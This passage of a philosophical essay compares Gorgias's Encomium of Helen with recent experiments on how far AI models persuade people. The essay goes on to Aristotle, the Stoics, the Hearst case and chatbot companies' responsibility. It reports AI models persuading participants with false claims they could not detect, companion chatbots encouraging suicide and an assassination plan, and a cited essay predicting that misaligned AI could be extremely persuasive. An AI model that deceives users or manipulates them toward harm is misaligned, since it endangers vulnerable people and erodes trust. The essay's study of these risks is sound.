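In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, however, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether the participant felt that the partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

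This makes it harder to say whether the machines informed people or overpowered them. The participants responded to apparent evidence, as people do when someone informs them, but responded in much the same way when it was false. They learned nothing in Plato's sense, because they could not have said why the claims were true. Section 11 of the *Helen* describes their position well, since they had to rely on opinion for what they could not check. But this supports only the more modest defence that Gorgias passed over, that Paris deceived Helen.

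Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why the number of claims matters, and how close the machines came to overpowering anyone depends on the reason. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Under the first two explanations, the listener is still weighing what she hears. Under the third, she is merely impressed by the length of the list, which is closer to the enchantment of the soul that Gorgias describes.

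The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections. That would be the closest thing in these experiments to a stronger man holding a weaker one. But participants could take time over a reply, or end the conversation after the second exchange. And opinions formed without much thought usually fade quickly, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

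### From opinions to actions

Helen's accusers blame her for the act of sailing to Troy, regardless of what she believed about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

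Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased signing by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only fifteen conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they may have missed a modest link. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

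This is good evidence for Futter's distinction between belief-persuasion and action-persuasion, but it poses a problem for Helen's defence. Signing a petition is very different from leaving a husband, so the comparison may not hold. But if speech most easily moves people to do what they were already inclined to do, then Paris's success suggests that Helen already partly wanted to go. Persuasion would then differ from abduction, which doesn't require the victim to be partly willing.

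The effects also fade. Gorgias says that frightening sights stay engraved on the mind, and he uses similar language for persuasion. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up five to ten months after the study of debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants who received a new £1 bonus gave no more than the control group.

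The fading of a speech's effect does not show that people could have resisted it at the time. A sleeping draught wears off by morning, but nobody stays awake by choice after drinking one. Fading matters more when people can reverse what they were persuaded to do. A voter who changes her mind in March can change it again before a November election, but Helen soon sailed away and could not easily turn back.

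### What an average cannot show

Gorgias compared speech with drugs, and these experiments are designed like drug trials. A trial compares the average outcome of patients who take a drug with that of similar patients who do not. Such a comparison provides little evidence about whether speech compels anyone, as one result illustrates.

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, cite an experiment that Goldstein and colleagues published in 2024, using propaganda written by GPT-3. The model is long obsolete, but the result includes the number of people who agreed without the propaganda, which makes the arithmetic easy. After reading it, 43.5% of participants agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of a control group. For every 1,000 readers:

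- About 244 would have agreed anyway.
- 435 agreed after reading, so the propaganda added about 191.
- 565 did not agree even after reading.

So the propaganda persuaded about a quarter of the 756 people who would not otherwise have agreed, and failed to persuade the rest. This assumes that it put off nobody who would have agreed without it. If it put off 50 such people, it must have persuaded 241 others to reach the same total. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but in either case 565 people did not agree.

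The experiment would produce the same percentages whether the propaganda left the 191 no choice or each of them thought about it, could have rejected it, and found it convincing. It compares what people did after reading with what they would have done without reading, but the compulsion thesis is about what else they could have done after reading. More participants or a bigger effect would not help. Even if all 1,000 had agreed, they might have been able to refuse, like the audience that leaves a burning theatre.

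Tappin, who worked on the petition experiments and both of the large studies of political opinion, uses drug trials in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* to argue that the size of an effect, and even whether it is good or bad, depends on what would have happened otherwise. A drug can look beneficial compared with a placebo but useless, or even harmful, compared with the treatment patients would otherwise have received.

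Tappin finds the same pattern with chatbots. Their persuasive effect is large compared with no persuasion, smaller compared with a written message, and uncertain compared with a video advertisement. In studies of factual knowledge, people who explored a topic with a chatbot ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did not explore it, about as accurate as those of people who searched the internet, and sometimes less accurate than those of people who read material by experts. The contest with human persuaders fits this pattern too. The AI's effect was about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, but only 4 to 8 points compared with a person making the same case.

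If Tappin is right, there is no single answer to how powerful speech is. Paris's speech may have been what made Helen leave, if she would otherwise have stayed in Sparta. If she was so unhappy there that she would have left with the next visitor, the speech made no difference. And if his looks had already decided her, a clumsy speech could only have made her less likely to go. Gorgias tells us too little about Helen to know which of these was the case.

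### Warning the listener

Two recent experiments come closer to testing whether people could have resisted. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that was trying to change their political views. Participants in the first experiment discussed housing, and those in the second discussed one of fifteen topics. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

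Participants who had not read the warning moved an average of about 8.4 points in the AI's direction. The warning roughly halved this shift. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection.

The true reduction may be larger. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Some of the 8.4 points was therefore probably not persuasion, and a warning could not have removed it. On the other hand, people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that it worked on them.

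Random assignment makes the warned and unwarned groups alike, so many of the unwarned people who changed their minds would have changed them less if they had read the few sentences of warning. They evidently had some ability to resist and did not use it. This is hard to reconcile with the compulsion thesis, since learning that her captor has selfish motives does not help a captive resist.

A defender of Gorgias could reply that the warning worked like an antidote. An antidote may halve the effect of a poison, but this does not show that patients without it could have resisted the poison by trying. On this view, the warning changed the listeners' condition, and those who never received it remained helpless.

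The reply has some force, because the experiment shows only what people can do once someone has warned them. But the warning was not much like wax, because the participants still heard everything the AI had to say. The warning only gave them a reason to doubt it, which they had to apply for themselves, and doubt does not generally weaken a drug. An adult could also have thought of the warning unaided. Helen, for example, could have realized that Paris might exaggerate the attractions of his city because he wanted her to run away with him.

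About half the movement remained after the warning. Some of the people who still moved may have been unable to resist. Others may have remembered the warning, considered the arguments and found them good. Orchinik and Rand note that the issues they used have reasonable arguments on both sides. As with the propaganda, the percentages can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### The case that people are hard to persuade

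The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks Gorgias's picture of the listener is wrong. He argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and he applied the argument to AI in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Mercier's main reason is evolutionary. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would eventually evolve to stop listening. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. The dogs can trust the signal because a sick or injured gazelle could not jump like that, so they avoid a hopeless chase. Mercier thinks human beings can safely learn so much from one another only because they check what they hear. They ask whether it fits what they already believe, whether the arguments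 are good, and whether the speaker is trustworthy. He calls these habits open vigilance.

Gorgias thinks that ignorance makes people easy to persuade, but Mercier says that people who cannot check a claim, and have no reason to trust its source, generally keep the view they had. He thinks most attempts at mass persuasion fail, largely because almost everyone ignores them. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about persuasive AI, since even a very convincing book has no effect on people who don't read it. He also accepted his interviewer's suggestion that the persuasiveness of machines would level off not far above that of the most persuasive people. But he said that he knew little about language models, and the interview predates the large experiments.

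The experiments count less against Mercier than one might expect. The best individual human persuader in the contest with AI, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, four points behind the AI's average in the same experiments. Whether that gap puts the AI "far above" the debater is a matter of judgment. The warning gave people a reason to distrust the source and made them harder to persuade, as open vigilance predicts. Mercier's point about attention also stands, because the participants were paid to sit through the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would do so unpaid.

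Other results fit Mercier's view badly. Vigilant listeners should have had some sense of when their partner was making things up, but the participants had almost none. Mercier could answer that people judge claims mainly by their source, and the participants were talking to an anonymous stranger. But then they should have kept their old opinions, and on average they did not. He also says that people readily give up a wrong answer to a logic problem when shown a good argument. The success of Clark's lying machine makes this look too optimistic.

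The results slightly support Gorgias's view that ignorance makes people easier to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But this difference is small, so knowing more about a subject gave much less protection than section 11 implies.

### A floor and not a ceiling

The usual reply to Mercier is that experiments show only the minimum that persuasive speech can achieve. The conversations were text exchanges between strangers that lasted minutes, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The models will also improve. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that training a model with ten times the computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and that better training methods would add more. In one of their methods, a model wrote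 at least a dozen replies and sent the one that another program judged most persuasive. The researchers say the gain from this method is probably a lower bound, because the program chose only among replies that followed the same strategy.

This is right about what speech could do to an attentive listener, but less clearly right about daily life, where most people would close the window long before the fourteenth minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far, however good the speaker, so persuasion may have a limit that nobody has reached yet.

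*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a pessimist's estimate of how persuasive speech could be. The essay predicts that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a long-standing adviser is secretly working against them. It does not predict that anyone could persuade them that 1 + 1 = 3. The adviser example would have interested Gorgias, because Odysseus did almost exactly this to Palamedes with forged evidence. Gorgias could also have accepted the limit, since people can check a sum for themselves but usually have to rely on opinion about an adviser's loyalty.

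More persuasive speech would not by itself support the claim that speech compels people. Even if a machine persuaded 95 people in 100, we would still need to know whether those 95 could have refused. We could find out as Orchinik and Rand did, by giving some of them reasons to resist. If warnings, rewards for holding out and time to think all made no difference, it would be reasonable to call the speech irresistible. No experiment described here has found speech like that.

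In section 12, Gorgias claims that speech constrains every soul it persuades. A single listener who was persuaded but could have refused would make this false, and the experiments with warnings make it very likely that there are a great many. Some speech may still be irresistible to some listener, but to defend Helen on that basis, Gorgias would need evidence that Paris's speech was irresistible to her, and his only evidence is that she went with him.

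## Whether being persuaded removes blame

Even if hardly any woman in Helen's place could have turned Paris down, her accusers could still blame her for being the sort of person who gives in, for listening to him at all, or for staying in Troy afterwards. They could also argue that people are sometimes to blame even when they could not have refused. Greek writers made all of these replies, the earliest around the time Gorgias wrote.

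### Hecuba's reply

In Euripides's *Trojan Women* (trans. 1906), Troy has fallen and Helen has to defend herself to Menelaus, who has come to kill her. Hecuba asks him to let Helen speak first so that Hecuba can answer her.

Helen begins by blaming other people. Hecuba gave birth to Paris, and Priam let him live although he was bound to bring ruin. Aphrodite promised Helen to Paris and then came with him to Sparta, where Menelaus left him in the house and sailed to Crete. Helen says she has asked herself what she was thinking when she followed a stranger, and she answers that even Zeus is Aphrodite's slave, so she deserves pardon. She adds that after Paris died she tried to climb down the walls of Troy on ropes, but another Trojan, Deiphobus, took her as his wife by force.

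In Euripides's *Trojan Women*, Helen never says that Paris talked her into leaving, so Hecuba's reply is about gods, love and force, though much of it would apply to persuasion too. Bieda (2024), in *Querer, poder y fortuna en el Encomio de Helena de Gorgias*, finds parallels in the play for all four of Gorgias's causes, but for persuasion he has to use a line from before Helen's speech, in which Menelaus calls Paris a deceiver of his host.

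Euripides's Hecuba argues that Aphrodite had no need to visit Sparta. Paris was handsome, and when Helen saw him, "your mind straight became your Aphrodite". Hecuba says people blame the goddess for their own follies, and that Aphrodite's name begins like the Greek word for senselessness. She also denies that Paris took Helen by force, since no Spartan heard Helen cry for help, though her brothers were still alive. In Troy, nobody caught Helen trying to kill herself with a noose or a knife, as a wife who missed her husband might have done. Hecuba says she often offered to smuggle Helen out to the Greek ships, but Helen hated the idea.

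Gorgias could accept much of Hecuba's argument. She says that Helen's senses left her when she saw Paris in his gold clothes, which is very close to what Gorgias says about love and sight. They disagree only about whether Helen's mind acted or was acted on. Gorgias could also explain why nobody heard Helen cry for help. A persuaded woman approves of what is happening, so her silence is evidence against abduction but not against persuasion.

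Helen's refusal of offers to leave Troy is harder for Gorgias to excuse, because he defends only her voyage there. The experiments with chatbots found that the effects of persuasion usually fade, and Helen had ten years to reconsider. If the effect of Paris's speech wore off after a year or two, she needs another excuse for staying. Gorgias might say that she was afraid to go back, and the fear was reasonable, since Menelaus has come to kill her. But that defence would rest on danger rather than on Paris's speech.

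Menelaus agrees with Hecuba that Helen left his palace willingly and brought Aphrodite into her defence for show, and he orders her to be stoned. The audience knew from the *Odyssey* that he would take her home and live with her. Hecuba evidently fears this, because before the debate she warns him not to look at Helen in case desire overcomes him. So even Helen's accuser thinks the sight of a beautiful person is dangerous, though she also thinks a man who knows the danger can look away.

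### If pleasure compels, everything does

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls an act compelled when its origin is outside the person and he contributes nothing to it. His examples are a man whom the wind carries off and a man whom captors carry off. This clears Helen if Paris carried her to the ship. Aristotle then considers someone who claims that pleasant and noble things also compel us, since they too are outside us. He has three objections:

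- People do everything they do for the sake of such things, so every act would be compelled.
- People who act under compulsion find it painful, but people who act for pleasure enjoy it.
- It is absurd to take the credit for one's noble acts and blame pleasant things for one's base ones, when the real fault is being so easily caught.

Echeñique (2012), in *El Encomio de Helena y la responsabilidad moral*, thinks this passage may be a reply to Gorgias, though nobody can be certain. On his reading, Gorgias's arguments about force, speech and love are one argument. Force excuses people because it comes from outside them. Speech excuses them because it works through their emotions, which are also caused from outside, by what they see or hear described. But nearly everything we do starts with something we perceive, so the argument would excuse nearly everything anyone does.

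In a 2016 essay on the *Helen*, Barney says Gorgias might be concluding either that nobody is ever responsible for anything, or only that people are not responsible for acts like Helen's, which are irrational, self-destructive or wrong.

Aristotle's objection that every act would be compelled applies to the broad conclusion. Gorgias could accept that every act is compelled, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. But he would then have to stop calling Paris a wrongdoer, and his defense of Helen requires someone else to have done wrong.

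The narrow conclusion lets people keep the credit for acting well while escaping blame for acting badly, which Aristotle finds absurd. Gorgias has a better answer here, because treating good and bad acts differently need not be absurd. Someone who does right because she sees that it is right has everything she needs to act well, while someone who does wrong under a spell may have been unable to see what was wrong with it. Similarly, we praise a pupil for following a proof even if she could not help accepting it, but we would not blame her for missing a step that nobody had taught her to understand. Gorgias would still have to show that Helen was unable to see why she should stay, and not just that she ignored the reason.

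Echeñique develops Aristotle's remark about being easily caught into an argument about character. Gorgias says that we do not choose the nature of the things we see. This is true of a shield's roundness, which does not depend on who is looking, but a shield is alarming only to someone who wants to avoid it. Likewise, Troy could attract Helen only because of what she already cared about, so part of the cause was in her.

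Gorgias could reply, Echeñique suggests, that some things affect everyone alike. If an army alarms everyone who sees it, the alarm is not a sign of anyone's particular character. Echeñique answers that a brave man may see that an army is alarming without panicking or running away. Likewise, even if Paris had dazzled every woman in Sparta, not all of them would have sailed with him.

Aristotle allows one defense that Gorgias could use. He says that we pardon people who do wrong under pressure that overstrains human nature and that no one could withstand. Helen would be pardoned if Paris's speech put her under such pressure. But the standard is what human beings in general can withstand, so being unusually easy to persuade would not excuse her. Aristotle also thinks there are acts that nothing can force us to do. In a lost play by Euripides, Alcmaeon explains what "forced" him to kill his mother,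 and Aristotle finds his reasons ridiculous.

Aristotle also says that nobody encourages us to do what is not in our power, because there is no point in persuading someone not to feel hot or hungry. By this reasoning, Paris would have had no reason to talk to Helen unless leaving was up to her. Gorgias has a good counterexample in consolation. A grieving man cannot stop grieving at will, but kind words may still relieve him, so speech can change things that are not in the hearer's power. However, walking to a ship is normally in our power, and Gorgias has to explain why it was not in Helen's.

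### The man who chose to drink

Aristotle's discussion of drunkenness shows why Gorgias's comparison of speech with drugs is not enough to excuse Helen, though it seems to help her. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but lawgivers double his penalty because he could have avoided getting drunk, and his drunkenness caused his ignorance. We also punish people whose ignorance comes from carelessness, since they could have taken care.

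If speech is a drug, we need to know how Helen came to take it. Gorgias could answer that everyone knows that wine intoxicates, but nobody can tell beforehand which conversation will. Helen would then be less like a drunk than like someone whose host has drugged her wine. In the *Odyssey*, Helen herself drugs her guests' wine, and nobody would blame them for the effect. She also had little choice about listening to Paris at first, because he was a guest and Menelaus had gone to Crete and left her to entertain him.

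This is a fair answer about the first conversation. But a drinker usually notices that he is getting drunk while he can still stop, and Helen must have noticed at some point that her guest was trying to seduce her. If she could have left the room then and did not, she is partly to blame for what followed. Aristotle similarly says that a man who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but that it was up to him whether to throw it.

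Gorgias could still argue that Helen deserves less blame. Listening too long to a charming guest is a much smaller fault than abandoning a husband, and someone who could not foresee where listening would lead is less guilty than someone who planned to elope.

Gorgias's theory also becomes a weaker excuse as more people learn of it. Anyone who has heard the *Helen* has been warned that speech can act like a drug, so she cannot easily plead ignorance if she lets a persuasive stranger keep talking.

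### Chrysippus's cylinder

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, had to defend blame against a much broader objection than the one that Paris persuaded Helen. He believed in fate, and Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (trans. 1927) reports that he defined it as an eternal and unalterable series of events, like a chain. His critics objected that if fate settles everything, nobody should be blamed for anything.

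Cicero reports that Chrysippus answered with a comparison. If someone pushes a cylinder and a cone, the push starts both moving, but their different shapes make the cylinder roll forwards and the cone spin round.

Chrysippus thought that the mind works similarly. It receives an impression from outside, such as the appearance that Troy would be a delightful place to live, and then either assents to it, which means accepting it as true, or does not. He says that an impression stamps its form on the mind, much as Gorgias says that persuasion stamps the soul. But Gorgias treats the stamping as the whole process, while Chrysippus thinks it only prompts assent, which depends on the mind that receives the impression. On this view, Paris could make an impression on Helen, but whether she assented to it depended on her own mind.

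Chrysippus can grant Gorgias that the speech was irresistible to Helen and still blame her, provided that it was irresistible because of what she was like. In his analogy, a cylinder pushed down a slope cannot help rolling, but it rolls because of its own shape. This is the most serious challenge to the principle that people are not to blame for doing what they could not refuse to do.

Ordinary judgements partly support him. We admire a thoroughly honest official who, as we say, could not possibly take a bribe. If we say that a greedy official could never turn one down, we do not usually regard this as an excuse. In both cases "could not" describes the person's character rather than an external constraint, such as the chains that keep a prisoner from escaping.

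Gorgias could answer that Helen did not choose the nature and upbringing that made her easy to persuade, just as Chrysippus's cylinder did not make itself round. Chrysippus held that well-made minds cope easily with what fate brings, while rough and uneducated ones keep going wrong. Gorgias could call it bad luck to have the second kind of mind. He would be right, but the same is true of every vice, so this answer leads back to the conclusion that nobody is responsible for anything.

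His other answer, that speech may shape the cylinder as well as push it, is better. According to section 15, what we see moulds the soul even in its *tropoi*, its ways or habits, and Bieda takes this to mean that our character does not depend on us. Gorgias gives persuasion the same power. If a man files a block into a cylinder and then pushes it, he causes both the movement and the rolling. Likewise, if Paris gave Helen new desires and then appealed to them, he also caused her assent.

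If Paris's persuasion had remade Helen's character, she would have a real excuse, but one visit hardly seems long enough to do that to a grown woman. More plausibly, he appealed to desires she already had. The excuse fits someone whom other people have isolated and worked on for months much better than it fits Helen.

### Degrees of responsibility

Most of these replies suggest that Helen deserves some blame, though less than if she had planned the voyage herself. According to two recent readings, Gorgias's own text contains something like a scale of responsibility.

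Bieda argues that Gorgias arranges his four causes from the most external to the most internal. The gods are wholly beyond Helen's reach. A violent man is at least human, so she might in principle have dissuaded him. Speech works inside her soul and makes her act while she thinks she is doing what she wants. Love is so internal that she alone can seem responsible. But Gorgias describes all four, even love, as misfortunes that came to her from outside, since love begins with the sight of someone else's body. Bieda thinks it significant that so skilful a speaker expected his audience to find this plausible, though he does not insist that Gorgias believed it.

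Rickert (2023) argues in *Gorgias's Encomium to Helen as an Existential and Protreptic Logos* that the causes Gorgias gives for Helen's going to Troy form a cycle, and that this order lets him distinguish degrees of responsibility.

Section 19 gives some support for degrees of blame. Gorgias says that if love is a human illness and a kind of ignorance in the soul, we should not condemn it as a fault but regard it as a misfortune. So he had words for different kinds of failure. Aristotle later distinguished three kinds, in a classification that Bieda cites. In a misfortune, the person neither starts the act nor knows what he is doing. In an error, he starts it without knowing. In an injustice, he starts it and knows. If Paris lied to Helen and she then walked to the ship, she started the act in ignorance, so Aristotle's classification would make it an error. An error may still deserve blame,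 depending on why the person did not know.

Gorgias never uses his distinctions to assign degrees of blame, because he needs a full acquittal in all four cases. If Helen was a little to blame when speech persuaded her and more to blame when she fell in love, he has not cleared her as he promised. Rickert's idea of degrees is still a more believable account of responsibility than a complete acquittal.

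### Three excuses

Modern law and philosophy recognise several excuses that a persuaded person might try. She might plead that someone threatened her (duress), that she was ignorant through no fault of her own, or that she had temporarily lost the ability to respond to reasons.

The American case of Patricia Hearst tested whether coercive persuasion could excuse a crime. In February 1974 a small armed group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped Hearst, a 19-year-old student from a rich newspaper family. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks and threatened to kill her. In April she announced on tape that she had joined them, and twelve days later security cameras filmed her with a gun during a bank robbery in San Francisco. At her trial in 1976, psychiatrists testified that the group had changed her by coercive persuasion, often called brainwashing. The law had no separate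 defence of that name, so her lawyers used the evidence to support a plea of duress, but the jury convicted her.

An American defendant who pleads duress generally has to show that she reasonably feared immediate death or serious injury and had no reasonable chance to escape. Helen fails this test because Paris made her an offer without threatening her, and she could have refused it and gone on living in Sparta as before.

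Aristotle's examples help explain why threats matter. In one, a tyrant holds a man's family and orders him to do something shameful. In another, a captain throws his cargo overboard to save his crew. Aristotle considers such acts closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the person chooses them at the time. We forgive such acts, and may even praise them, when they were worth choosing in the circumstances. Gorgias can't defend Helen this way, since he does not claim that going to Troy was sensible.

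Hearst had a much better case. She said that her captors had made her take part in the robbery and would have shot her if she had refused. But a month later she was waiting alone in a van outside a shop in Los Angeles when the staff tried to detain two of the group for shoplifting, and she fired at the building to help them escape. She could have driven off instead. The prosecution also pointed out that she had kept a stone charm given to her by one of her captors, a man she said had raped her. Much like Hecuba, the prosecution looked at what the woman did when nobody was forcing her.

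Aristotle distinguishes ignorance of the circumstances from ignorance of what one ought to do. A man who gives someone a drink to save his life, not knowing that it will kill him, deserves pity and pardon, but a man who does not know that murder is wrong does not. Helen would have a good excuse if Paris had told her that Menelaus was dead, or that they were only going for a short sail, but not if he had merely convinced her that wives may leave their husbands when they like.

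Aristotle adds that someone who acts through ignorance must be sorry afterwards for the act to count as involuntary. If Helen enjoyed herself in Troy and refused to go home, as Hecuba says, then even a lie by Paris would not make her departure involuntary. But the test seems too strict. Whether Helen knew the facts when she boarded the ship cannot depend on how she felt years later, though her later feelings may be evidence of what she would have done if she had known.

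Hearst knew that her companions were robbing a bank, but she also said her captors had convinced her that the FBI would kill her if it found her. If she reasonably believed this, escape would have looked as dangerous to her as staying. Persuasion can therefore support a plea of duress by making someone believe in a threat that does not exist. Paris could have done the same to Helen by telling her that Menelaus meant to murder her. She would then deserve to be excused because she believed her life was in danger, rather than because his speech was too strong to resist.

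The excuse that comes closest to what Gorgias needs is that the persuaded person lost the capacity to respond to reasons. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an act only if they were able to recognise reasons against it and to act on them. On this view, merely ignoring those reasons does not excuse them. A useful test is to ask what they would have done if the reasons had been different.

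Gorgias's panicking soldiers might fail this test. If they would have kept running even after someone shouted that the approaching army was on their side, fear had made them unable to respond to new information. Helen seems to pass, because by her own account in Euripides she left the house by stealth, so she could still try to avoid discovery. If a servant had told her that Menelaus's ship was entering the harbour, she would presumably have waited.

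A defender could reply that Helen might have been able to respond to the risk of being caught but not to her duty to her husband. Something can blind people to the point of an act while they remain clever about how to carry it out. That is possible, but there ought to be some sign of it, such as a sudden change in what she cared about, and Gorgias mentions none.

Hearst showed such a sign when, within about two months of the kidnapping, she took a new name and denounced her parents. Her lawyers could argue that she still planned and followed orders competently, but that captivity had destroyed her ability to weigh what her captors wanted against anything else. The jury may have disbelieved this or thought it did not amount to duress. Many people remained uneasy about the result. President Carter released her in 1979, after she served less than two years of a seven-year sentence, and President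 Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

Hearst is therefore a better example than Helen of someone whom other people reshaped and then used. But her captors changed her with guns, a locked closet and complete control over what she heard, as well as with talk. Even in this case, where persuasion has its strongest claim to excuse someone, force was responsible for much of the change, and Gorgias already had a separate argument for force.

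### The persuader's share

Gorgias writes as if only one party can be to blame. In a translation of the *Encomium of Helen*, he says that "it is right for the responsible one to be held responsible". The persuader takes all the blame in that work, whereas in the *Palamedes* it falls on the judges who are persuaded.

One person's blame does not reduce another's. If two men together push a third off a cliff, each is guilty of murder. So Paris can be fully to blame for persuading Helen, and she can still be to blame for leaving.

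Athenian politicians knew that citizens were tempted to blame speakers for decisions they had been persuaded to make. Bieda quotes a speech in Thucydides in which Pericles addresses citizens who have turned against him over the war with Sparta. He tells them that he has not changed but they have, because they let him persuade them when they were unharmed and regret it now that they are suffering. Thucydides later reports that after the disaster in Sicily the Athenians were furious with the orators who had recommended the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves. They had good reason to be angry about the bad advice, but they were wrong to ignore their own part in the decision.

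The persuader's blame depends on what he knew and intended and on the methods he used, while the hearer's depends on what she could have known and done. Often what increases one person's blame reduces the other's. If Paris lied, for example, he is more to blame and Helen less. But if he had told her honestly that they would both be doing wrong, and she had agreed, both would be badly at fault. If he had honestly and reasonably believed that Menelaus was dead, and she had believed him, perhaps neither would be.

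Sometimes the persuader carries all the blame. If a poisoner tells a nurse that his bottle contains medicine, and she has no reason to doubt him, he is the murderer and she is innocent. Gorgias would like Helen to be in the nurse's position. But the nurse is innocent because she did not know what was in the bottle, however well or badly the poisoner spoke.

Further back in the chain is whoever taught the persuader to speak, and Barney found Gorgias's excuse for such teachers a poor one.

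### When a chatbot persuades

When a chatbot persuades a user of something nobody intended, no one seems to bear the persuader's share of the blame. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that the company running the chatbot bears it. They begin with three cases: a Belgian man and an American teenager who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and another man who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with the encouragement of an AI companion.

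Their title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. Reports of suicides among young male readers followed its publication. Voinea and colleagues think chatbots are also a kind of fiction. Most users know that their chatbot companion is not a real person but play along, as children do in make-believe, and the feelings this produces are strong enough to influence them.

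They use a minimal test of responsibility. People are to blame for a harm to which they contributed if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Nobody has to have intended the harm. They then compare three kinds of creator:

- A novelist cannot change a book after publication, short of revising it, and cannot see how each reader takes it. Goethe therefore had little responsibility for what his readers did.
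- A video game company can watch for patterns of harmful behaviour among players and change the game, so it has more.
- A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the chatbot at any time. When users of the companion app Replika complained of sexual harassment by their chatbots, for example, the company reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play.

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company can be responsible for harm without predicting each sentence its chatbot produces, because it can foresee general kinds of harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and has the means to reduce them. They are replying to the view that chatbot companies have less responsibility than novelists because they do not write what the chatbot says and users do much to shape it.

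Voinea and colleagues also blame companies for how they design chatbots. Some chatbots remember past conversations, flatter users and say they missed them. Their messages appear in a window that looks just like a chat with a friend. These features make it harder for users, especially young or vulnerable ones, to remember that the companion is fictional, and companies have a commercial reason to want that. Voinea and colleagues recommend clearer reminders, limits on use by minors and continued monitoring. If a chatbot still repeatedly causes serious harm, they think the company may have to withdraw it.

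This is a convincing answer to the worry that there is no one to blame as Paris was blamed, though the company's fault is different. Paris meant to take Helen away, while a company that ignores a known danger is negligent, more like someone who knows their dog bites and leaves the gate open.

A company might try to avoid responsibility by not monitoring its users, but Voinea and colleagues can answer that some risks are foreseeable without monitoring because they follow from the design. Their idea that users are playing along also affects how much blame users deserve. A user who knows that the companion is make-believe has less excuse for doing what it tells him than one who has lost sight of this because of the design. The company's responsibility may therefore be greatest for the users who are least to blame, such as children.

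But the argument does not excuse users in general. An English court gave a nine-year sentence to the man who wanted to kill the Queen, although his chatbot had encouraged him and he was mentally ill. A court could hold, without contradiction, that he was responsible for his plan and that the company should have built a chatbot that did not praise the plan.

The argument also depends on the company keeping control. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then cannot read the conversations or correct the model, and is in much the same position as Goethe after *Werther* went on sale. The developer can still be to blame for harms it should have foreseen before publishing. After that, much of the responsibility passes to whoever turns the model into a companion and offers it to the public.
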